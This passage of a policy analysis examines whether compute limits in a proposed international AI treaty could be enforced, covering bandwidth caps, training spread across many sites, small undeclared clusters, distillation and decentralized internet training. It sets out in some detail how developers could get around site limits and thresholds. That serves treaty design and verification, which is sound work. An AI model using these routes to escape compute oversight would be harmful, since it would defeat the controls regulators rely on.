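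Looser limits could still block models too large to train in one pod. Training takes 8 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a GB200 rack can train a model of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters. For a bigger model, activations would have to cross the slow links for every token. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model of 60 trillion parameters under its limit of 125 MB per second would take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long. Under their stricter limit, Scher and Thiergart found that a pipeline across pods would process about 1,250 tokens per second even with hundredfold compression, 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's run.

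To spare inference, an agreement should therefore set the limit at the edge of a rack-sized pod, with separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, and leave the links inside the rack unrestricted. This would probably prevent companies from training the largest new models on chips reserved for inference, but it would not prevent reinforcement learning on models they already have. To prevent that, inspectors would need to control how often a pod may load new parameters, including small LoRA updates, and check that the owner has declared each version.

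## Does a site limit bind when one training run can use many sites?

Some developers openly own or rent several large sites. If a treaty capped every site at 147,500 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Colossus 2's size, such a developer could obey the cap at each site and still train one model across all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would fit into twelve capped sites. How much the cap would slow OpenAI depends on how long the twelve sites would have to wait for each other's data.

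### Two sites and a trillion parameters

Suppose two sites each hold a full copy of a one-trillion-parameter model. Each trains on different text, and after every step they exchange gradients, one 16-bit number per parameter, so each site sends the other 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. The table assumes that a step takes 6 seconds of computing, about as long as in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, and that the chips sit idle during the exchange.

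| Link between the sites | One exchange | Time per step, exchanging every step | Time per step, exchanging every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 640 s | 646 s | 12.4 s |
| 1 Tbit/s | 16 s | 22 s | 6.2 s |
| 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 s | 7.6 s | 6.0 s |
| 16 Pbit/s | 0.001 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |

A terabit is a thousand gigabits, and a petabit is a thousand terabits. The first row is the bandwidth threshold in the MIRI draft, and the last is the low end of what Meta reports between two of its data center regions. At 25 Gbit/s, training would take over a hundred times as long as on one site if the developer exchanged gradients at every step. Exchanging every 100 steps cuts the average traffic a hundredfold, and training then takes about twice as long as on one site.

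A developer can therefore get around a site limit by buying fast links, by exchanging data less often, or both.

The distance between sites adds little delay if each site has its own copy of the model. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought that standard training would struggle to overcome this delay. That would be true if the sites split each layer between them, because they would have to wait for each other at every layer. Sites with their own copies need to wait only once per step, and 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a six-second step.

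### Buying fast links: 10 GW over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimated what a very large training run across many sites would need. The design uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber ring connects them. Together, the sites would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. They could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4.

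Epoch AI chose a demanding case, a model with 72 trillion parameters that learns from 2,000 trillion tokens, and relied on ordinary data parallelism with an exchange at every step. The calculation runs as follows:

- Each step processes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds.
- Epoch AI allows the exchange 5% of that time, or roughly 250 milliseconds.
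- The gradients come to 1.15 petabits, which a 6 Pbit/s link carries in about 190 milliseconds.
- Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the ring, which brings the total to about 220 milliseconds.

The run would therefore take at most five days longer than on one giant campus. Burying the fiber would cost about $290 million, and the switches would cost $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the buildings' $90 billion cost, and the GPU racks would cost another $150 billion.

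The design depends most on batch size. Beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch stops improving the training step, and Epoch AI estimated that limit by extrapolating from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were also the maximum for the 10 GW run, each step would take less than 0.3 seconds, and the exchange between sites would add most of another step's time. The developer would then need several times the bandwidth or a training method that exchanges data less often.

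The other assumptions matter less. Epoch AI left out the amplifiers along the route, but estimates that they would add at most about $5 million. The assumed 6 Pbit/s links are 30 times as fast as a modern transatlantic cable, but since 2025 Meta has reported links two to eight times faster than 6 Pbit/s.

None of the 23 sites would exceed a limit of 1 GW. A limit of 100 MW would force the developer to use a hundred sites, but each link would carry about the same amount of data, because traffic in a ring depends on the size of the model and hardly on the number of sites. At Epoch AI's prices, the switches for a hundred sites would cost about $510 million. If the route stayed the same length, the whole network would cost $800 million, still less than 1% of the cost of construction. A site with 32,000 GB300s has about 26 Pbit/s of network adapter capacity, enough for two such links with half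 left over for its own traffic.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get the power, partly because these are more reliable and need fewer permits. A future training method might also favor a single site by needing much more communication than today's methods, and a site limit would start to bind if developers came to depend on such a method. But training has been moving toward synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across sites.

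### Exchanging less often

Low-communication training lets a developer join sites without petabit links. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for a fixed number of local steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up what the site has learned.
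4. The sites average these differences.
5. An outer update applies the average to the starting parameters, and every site begins the next round from the result.

In symbols, if M sites start from θ and site m ends with θₘ, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

and the outer update moves θ against Δ. The update has momentum, which means that it also keeps moving in the direction of earlier rounds. The researchers found that momentum produced much better models than simply averaging the sites' parameters.

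With 100 local steps between synchronizations, DiLoCo sends a hundredth as much data as ordinary training, but still sends it all at once. On a 25 Gbit/s link, the trillion-parameter model would train for ten minutes and then wait more than ten minutes for the transfer to finish.

Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, removes most of that wait. It divides the model into fragments and sends them one after another while the chips keep computing. In Google's recent tests, the model has 24 fragments. The sites send one at every step, and it has two steps to arrive. For the trillion-parameter model, each fragment would be 83 GB, so sending one every six-second step would require a steady 111 Gbit/s. Rounding each number to 4 bits before sending it would reduce that to 28 Gbit/s.

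In both versions, a slow or broken site holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model at its own speed. Each learner sends fragments of its copy to a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

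The synchronizer waits for a minimum number of learners (one, in most tests) and then for a short grace period for others to join. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends the updated fragment back to all learners. A learner that fails can copy a recent version of the model from another learner and rejoin while the rest keep training.

### What Google ran and what it simulated

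In its real test most relevant to a site limit, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners across the United States, with three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), gives the bandwidth between regions as 2 to 5 Gbit/s and says existing internet connections between data centers can provide it. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, and more than 20 times faster than ordinary data parallelism over the same links.

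Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. But a treaty that limited bandwidth between sites would create these same conditions, so the comparison is fair for judging such a rule.

In separate runs to test model quality, a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 70.1% with ordinary training. At 9 billion parameters, the scores were 68.0% and 67.8%. These differences are small enough to be noise.

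The bandwidth requirements, however, come from a simulation. The table shows how many gigabits per second a 5-billion-parameter model would need for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing.

| Method | 2 data centers, 1 s steps | 8 data centers, 1 s steps | 2 data centers, 5 s steps | 8 data centers, 5 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 113 | 198 | 23 | 40 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
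| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Douillard contrasts 198 Gbit/s with 0.84 Gbit/s. The method itself accounts for a factor of about 60, and rounding to 4 bits accounts for the remaining factor of four. In a test on a smaller model, rounding to 4 bits raised the error on unseen text by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%, so developers can't cut traffic much further this way.

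Google also simulated hardware failures, since its real experiments used thousands of chips, not a million. In the simulation, each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. The researchers measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training:

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One system that stops at every failure | 72% | 27% |
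| One elastic system, which carries on with fewer chips | 88% | 58% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% |

The announcement compares 88% with 27%, but the fairer baseline is the 58% for elastic systems, which developers already know how to build. The gain over 58% is still big enough that a developer with a million chips might divide them into learners for reliability, even inside a single building. Its software would then be ready to run across many sites when a treaty came into force.

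Learners can also join and leave during a run. In one test, a run that started with four learners grew to as many as 16 for part of the time and finished in 62% of the original time. Another test mixed two generations of Google's chips. An owner could therefore lend a site to a run for a night, or add a site with older hardware, which makes it hard to say which sites belong together.

### A less flattering test, and how much it proves

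Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, got worse results from the same basic method. They trained one language model on three public supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. It reached a perplexity of 34.7 on unseen text, while a model that trained the same number of steps on Snellius alone reached 28.2. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.)

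An earlier run on two of the machines reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, while the centralized run took less than six. Unequal hardware caused part of the delay. Until the researchers gave the faster site more work, it spent up to three quarters of each round waiting for the slower one.

Each round spent about 110 seconds exchanging and saving the model, however long the sites trained between exchanges. That was 32% of the total time with 100 local steps, 5.7% with 1,000 and 3.1% with 2,000. The model file was only about 1.4 GB, which a 2 Gbit/s link can carry in under six seconds. Most of the delay probably came from the software and the available connections, and a company with its own network could remove it.

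The loss of quality matters more, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would carry over to a large run. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and its speed and running time imply that it was trained on about 4 billion tokens. Google's results suggest that the gap closes as runs grow. With a 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly below ordinary training after 26 billion tokens (54.4% against 55.1%) and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion (64.9% against 64.5%). Settings also matter a lot at this scale. Palanciyan and colleagues improved their centralized run from 28.2 to 24.5 just by raising the learning rate, a change more than half as large as the gap they attributed to the method. They describe their work as a proof of concept and did not test the model on practical tasks.

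Google's experiments were also small compared with the leading developers' training runs. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 took around 17,000 times as much. *MuLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, tests a variant of DiLoCo with a better optimizer for the local steps. The variant stayed competitive with ordinary training at 15 billion parameters, and it performed better than DiLoCo as the number of workers grew. Runs over the public internet have reached 72 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a run using these methods at a trillion parameters.

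Another obstacle, described in *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is that every site must hold the whole model and send all of it in each round. The paper's system gives each site only some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts, and reduces communication by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with efficient existing methods. But the obstacle affects small sites, not large ones, because a trillion-parameter model fits into one or two racks during training and a 100 MW site has about 440 racks.

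A developer under a site limit could therefore use ordinary training over expensive links between sites, which is almost certain to work, or low-communication training over cheap links. The second method probably works at the largest scale, but no one has shown this publicly.

### What companies already do

Google has trained across sites since its first Gemini model in 2023. *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes, quotes Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian as saying that training ran "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and the groups exchanged data synchronously. Google has not disclosed how many sites took part or how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

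For Gemini 2.5, Google again split training between data centers. Epoch AI suspects it used two to four buildings close together. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was linking four sites in its Iowa and Nebraska region, three of them about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away. A rule that caps each building or campus would count these sites separately, although Google was preparing them to work as one.

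In 2025, NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta covers roughly 700 miles (1,100 km), according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber in the United States in a single year to extend its AI network. Alistair Speirs, Microsoft's general manager for Azure infrastructure, says in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a network of sites, rather than one, supports a single training job.

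Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site has 446,000 H100-equivalents. With Atlanta's 769,000, the pair has 1.2 million and would rank second to Colossus 2 in a register that counted linked sites as one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably uses the Wisconsin site.

OpenAI has adopted one network protocol for its largest NVIDIA GB200 supercomputers, including those at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater sites, and has trained several models with it. A shared protocol makes it easier for the sites to work together, but it isn't evidence that a single training run has spanned them. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes how the company extends AI clusters over multiple data centers, and Meta has installed a separate network layer at Prometheus for this purpose.

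No company appears to have confirmed that it trained a leading 2026 model on campuses hundreds of kilometers apart. This is only weak evidence that none has, because by 2024 developers had largely stopped publishing their methods for keeping huge runs going, as Patel and colleagues noted. Microsoft and Meta have clearly paid for the ability to train this way, so a treaty should assume that they can do so.

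### Rule 1: a limit for each site alone

Suppose the limit is 147,500 H100-equivalents per site and chips achieve 40% of their full 8-bit speed during training. Training a model with ten times as much computation as Grok 4 would then take about 16 months on one site. On ten linked sites, it would take about 50 days, plus up to two or three more for exchanging data between sites if the links were as good as those in Epoch AI's design.

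A rule that limits only individual sites would barely slow a developer that has ten sites and can afford the fiber to connect them. It would mostly slow smaller developers, which may have only one site or be unable to connect their sites in time, and even they could rent capacity from a cloud company that has already connected its own.

### Rule 2: adding up linked sites

A stricter rule would apply the same limit to the combined total of all sites used for one run. If inspectors could enforce it, the developer would again need 16 months, however many sites it owned. A treaty could borrow Scher and colleagues' definition of a "covered chip cluster", which counts chips together if fast links join them or if they work together.

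For large sites, the bandwidth half of the test would miss a determined violator, yet still treat a large cloud company's unrelated sites as one. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below the draft's threshold of 25 Gbit/s. Even two sites training the trillion-parameter model would need only about 7 Gbit/s if they exchanged 4-bit numbers once every 100 steps.

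The other half of the test is whether the sites work together. The treaty would need to count every site that contributes to a run toward that run's total, even if the site joins for one night, since Decoupled DiLoCo lets learners come and go. It would also have to group sites by developer rather than by owner. OpenAI trains at Abilene, which belongs to Oracle, and at Fairwater sites, which belong to Microsoft, so grouping by owner would miss a run that used both.

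Inspectors could enforce this rule only if they knew what the chips at each site were doing. But with that knowledge, they could directly limit the computation in each training run, which is closer to what the treaty is meant to control. Scher and Thiergart similarly would put more effort into tracking chips than into finding data centers, because distributed training lets many data centers act as one.

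### Rule 3: limiting the links as well

A third rule would keep the limit on each site and also cap the data passing between sites. In effect, it would treat a whole site as a fixed set. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adjusting such a cap to what each operator is permitted to do.

The difficulty is that inference also has to send data across the site's boundary. The table compares the traffic of a 100 MW, 440-rack site during training and during inference. The training rows assume two sites, the trillion-parameter model, six-second steps and a steady flow of data. With ten sites, the training traffic per site would be 1.8 times as high. The inference rows are Lucid Computing's estimates for one rack, multiplied by 440.

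| Use of the site | Traffic, each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, exchange at every step | 2,700 Gbit/s |
| Low-communication training, every 24 steps, 4-bit | 28 Gbit/s |
| Low-communication training, every 100 steps, 4-bit | 7 Gbit/s |
| Text inference in the usual formats | 21 Gbit/s |
| Text inference with bare tokens | 3.5 Gbit/s in, 0.7 Gbit/s out |

A cap of 25 Gbit/s would stop ordinary training across sites without affecting text inference. The developer would lose the method that is almost certain to work and have to rely on low-communication training at a scale where nobody has published results. That risk would be a deterrent when one run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but only until someone shows that low-communication training works at that scale.

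A cap on a site's total traffic cannot stop low-communication training while allowing normal inference, because a large site needs more bandwidth to serve text than to take part in a training run. Inference traffic grows with the number of racks, while training traffic depends on the size of the model. Capping traffic at the edge of each rack, as the previous section proposed, avoids this problem. The only way to separate training from inference at the edge of a site is to restrict users to bare tokens and cap outgoing data at about 0.7 Gbit/s. Training would then run at about a tenth of its normal speed, but the developer could recover some of that speed by taking more local steps per exchange, with some loss of quality.

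Reinforcement learning would be even harder to stop. One site could generate answers for another to learn from, and a 25 Gbit/s link would let the first site download a complete new version of the trillion-parameter model in 11 minutes.

The cap would also have to exempt ordinary business traffic, such as a cloud company copying customers' files between two sites. This is possible if the AI halls have their own connections. Meta, for instance, already uses a separate network for traffic from its data centers to outside carriers.

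Of the three rules, only Rule 2 would stop a developer with many sites from training faster than the limit is meant to allow, and it works only if inspectors can tell which sites share a run. Where they can't yet tell, Rule 3 is worth adding because it makes large runs riskier for the developer and removes the petabit links that make them easy. A treaty meant to slow the largest developers should not rely on Rule 1 alone.

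## What could small undeclared clusters achieve?

All three rules depend on inspectors knowing where the sites are. They would not know about an undeclared cluster, and the MIRI draft lets anyone own as many as 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. A cluster of that size is tiny compared with a 100 MW site, but its owner could run it for months or years.

### One cluster of 16 H100s

MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation, given in the notes to the treaty version on the If Anyone Builds It website, assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, meaning the chips do useful work at half their full speed. Each H100 then performs about 990 trillion operations per second, and the 16 together perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 731 days, and the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days.

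The notes call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 40% utilization, the longer run would take two and a half years.

The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to repeat the training of some well-known models. The exam scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models on the same version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

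| Model | Training computation | Time on 16 H100s | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | 2 months | 41.7% |
| LLM360 K2 | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 13 months | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 20 months | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.6 years | – |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 years | – |

DeepSeek-V3 also has about seven times as many parameters as 16 H100s can fit in memory during training. The best model in the table that the cluster could realistically produce is LLaMA-2-70B. Training it would take 20 months, and the owner would gain nothing, because Meta released the model in 2023 and anyone can download it.

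If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a cluster owner who wants a new model would do better to wait a year and then train for a year than to start now and train for two. Waiting gives the equivalent of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by today's methods, compared with 10²⁴ from training for both years.

The owner would need about 320 H100s, twenty times the limit, to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in one year. The chips would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. About 127 GB300s, less than two racks, would do the same work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and 2024, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

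Executive Order 14110 required reports on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No single limit on cluster size can match both thresholds. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s would take 200 years to reach the first and 73 days to reach the second. A cluster at the order's size threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second, could reach 10²³ FLOP in 17 minutes at full speed.

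### Why the same cluster can do more each year

Algorithmic progress is researchers' term for the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. The MIRI draft's threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, between 2012 and 2023.

More recent estimates are both higher and lower than it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a final estimate of twentyfold, despite the 60× in its title. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that small training runs have gained far less than earlier work assumed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all of these and gives a guess of tenfold.

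The last column of the table shows how low the limit would have to be after one year to give the same protection as a limit of 16 H100s does today.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction per year | Range | Limit after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 5 H100s |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, no distilled models | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 3 H100s |
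| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated by Epoch AI | Mostly algorithms, at 10²³ FLOP | 2.2-fold | – | 7 H100s |
| MIRI | Catching up with scores already reached | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Less than 1 H100 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2 H100s |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, which is how much less computation later developers need to reach a given test score once some model has reached it. For each score on an index of ten tests, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* tracks the smallest training run that had reached it by each date. The median reduction across scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate of 20-fold also draws on other studies.

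The owner of an undeclared cluster would be following others, so the right measure is how much computation the cluster would need to catch up with existing models. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months after the older model's release. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of the computation used for Qwen2.5-72B, and 16 H100s could perform that much in 19 months.

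But the method is very noisy. The annual reduction was twofold for one test score and 30,000-fold for another, and a reader argued that this spread makes the result unreliable. Newer models may also score higher because developers train with the tests in mind, or because the models use more computing when they answer. The same reader still predicted roughly a 13-fold reduction over the following year for one score, not far from the author's prediction of twentyfold.

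*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because their training computation figures don't include the computation used to train the stronger model. That makes sense for measuring progress in algorithms, but it makes the estimate too low for judging what an undeclared cluster could do, since the cluster's owner could also use other people's models. The main estimate also relies on only 12 models from three Llama families.

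Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead of comparing published models. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than ten, and others from the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten. The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold reduction for the same period.

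They attribute most of the gap to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, which nearly all language models use today. A transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The other change was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on.

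This is not reassuring about a cluster of 16 H100s, which is much larger than what they mean by small. Their experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 16 H100s perform a million times as much in two years. Epoch AI extrapolates their results to 10²³ FLOP and gets a rate of 2.2-fold a year. Even at that rate, the limit would have to fall to about 3 H100s after two years.

Past rates may still overstate progress under a treaty. Some of the gains came from methods that help only in large runs and from learning from ever stronger models. A treaty that stopped large runs would weaken both sources. MIRI also wants to restrict research on algorithms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper by Aaron Scher that examines more than 20 ways to verify such restrictions, including reviews of training code and international search warrants. Without such restrictions, an assumption of threefold progress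 a year is probably too low for the next few years, and MIRI's later estimate implies that a limit of 16 would be badly out of date within a year.

### Starting from a finished model

The owner of a small cluster can save a great deal of computation by distilling an existing model instead of training from nothing. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher, but an owner who can download a teacher doesn't have to do that training. Distillation alone would still leave the cluster's model behind the strongest model it could learn from.

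Developers rarely say whether they used distillation, so it is hard to estimate how much it has contributed to recent progress. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, released five years earlier, although both were trained with about the same amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that methods improved two- to fivefold a year, but some of gpt-oss-20b's score may come from distilling a stronger model.

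Further training of an open-weight model takes even less computation. Lidin and colleagues turned their own 72-billion-parameter model into a chat model by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, little more than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Sixteen H100s could do it in less than five days and stay below the MIRI draft's approval threshold.

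Reinforcement learning can also start from a finished model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers across the internet to generate practice answers for INTELLECT-2, a further-trained version of the open model QwQ-32B. Generating answers took four times as much computing as updating the model, so most of the work was inference.

The owner can also run a strong model as it is. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 GB at one byte each, about half the memory of 16 H100s, so a cluster too small to train V3 can still run it. Lowering the limit to 8 H100s would leave 640 GB, slightly too little, but the model would fit if the owner stored its parameters in fewer bits. Developers have released stronger open-weight models since V3 came out in 2024.

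Training thresholds do not apply to running a model, which may cost so little that the expense hardly matters. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Harder tasks would cost more, but a malicious user mainly needs a model that can do the task at all.

What an undeclared cluster can do this way depends mostly on which models developers have released. A paper by Peter Barnett says that releasing models with dangerous capabilities could make later restrictions unworkable. A limit on sites could delay training of the next such model but would not affect copies people already have.

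### Pooling computers over the internet

Owners whose clusters are too small to train a large model alone can pool them. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that are often confused in policy debates. Distributed training spreads one run over several clusters, as large companies do with their own sites. In decentralized training, a community of contributors provides the computers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that both could help developers stay below legal thresholds and make training runs harder to detect and shut down.

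Several groups have publicly trained models over ordinary internet connections. The table compares their training computation with that of Grok 4.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training computation | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times as much |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,000 times as much |
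| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times as much |

The gap with today's leading models is probably larger, because Grok 4 came out in 2025 and Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year.

Lidin and colleagues believed in March 2026 that Covenant-72B was the largest training run of this kind. Contributors could join and leave freely, though the project expected each to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Each contributor trained alone for 30 steps, compressed its update more than 146-fold and uploaded it to Cloudflare storage. A validator then tested a sample of the updates on small batches of text and chose which updates to include. Fewer people took part than planned, so the team had to extend the training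 schedule.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, with 57% as much training computation. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training methods make the comparison imprecise. LLaMA-2 was more than two years old by then. If training methods became even 2.2 times as efficient each year, a well-run project in one data center should have needed much less than 57% of LLaMA-2-70B's computation. The run is therefore good evidence that training over the internet works at this size, but weak evidence that it matches the best training in a data center.

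Eight B200s have about the same 16-bit speed as 18 H100s, so the MIRI draft would have required every contributor with that hardware to declare it, whether or not they joined the run.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used much weaker hardware. They trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and split the model among the participants so that none held all of it. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, but training continued, and the result came close to that of a comparison run at a single site. The network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s with the same theoretical computing speed.

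The total compute was still small. Under MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s could have done the same training in 19 days, less than half the time. At this scale, hundreds of consumer cards add less risk than one legal cluster.

Epoch AI is optimistic that internet training can work at the largest scale, which its forecast treats separately from whether anyone could gather enough chips for it. Ordinary data-parallel training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second, the upload speed of a typical home connection. But developers can exchange updates less often and compress them, and they have not yet combined all the known techniques. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression alone could have allowed INTELLECT-1's developers to train with 64 times as much computation.

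Adding participants reduces the model's quality, however. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training computation by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to produce an equally good model. That would be expensive but not impossible, and nobody has tested training at that scale.

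Gathering the chips looks harder. Epoch AI compares internet training with two earlier networks:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, that speed would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about 1 GW, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

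Decentralized runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If they and the largest company runs kept growing at their recent rates, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather as much computing as the leading companies use this decade.

Under a treaty with low thresholds, internet training should be compared with the threshold rather than with the leading companies' training runs. Training Covenant-72B took almost half of the MIRI draft's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and at a growth rate of twentyfold a year, the record for internet training doubles in less than three months. A network as fast as Folding@home could reach twenty times that threshold in 100 days. Under a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, internet training would become a problem later, and perhaps only if a network attracted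 money on the scale of Bitcoin.

The public projects also have weak points that a government could target. Covenant-72B depended on a validator and a commercial storage company, and Pluralis used a single program to control which machines could join its network. Both projects recruited openly, which a secret project could not do. Still, Rahman found in a 2026 modeling study for MIRI that small clusters working together could exceed every training threshold proposed so far, at added cost.

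### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

An undeclared cluster above the limit needs chips that the authorities have lost track of. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore relies first on locating and tracking a very large share of existing chips when the agreement starts. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, a government could do this by requiring owners to report their clusters, going through distributors' sales records, interviewing technicians who know how to build data centers, and sending the police where it suspects concealment. Barnett recommends tracking newly made chips as well.

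A registry would have to be almost complete to rule out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a run would take 320 H100s a year, and Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world in late 2025, 49,000 times as many. If a registry missed 1% of the total, the unregistered chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, ten times the computation used to train Grok 4.

Most missing chips would probably belong to many different owners with no reason to work together, which may be why MIRI does not insist on registering every sale of a powerful chip. According to the notes, few chips should remain unaccounted for once states have recorded their large clusters. This is plausible if a government cooperates, but a government that wants a secret project could leave chips off its own register.

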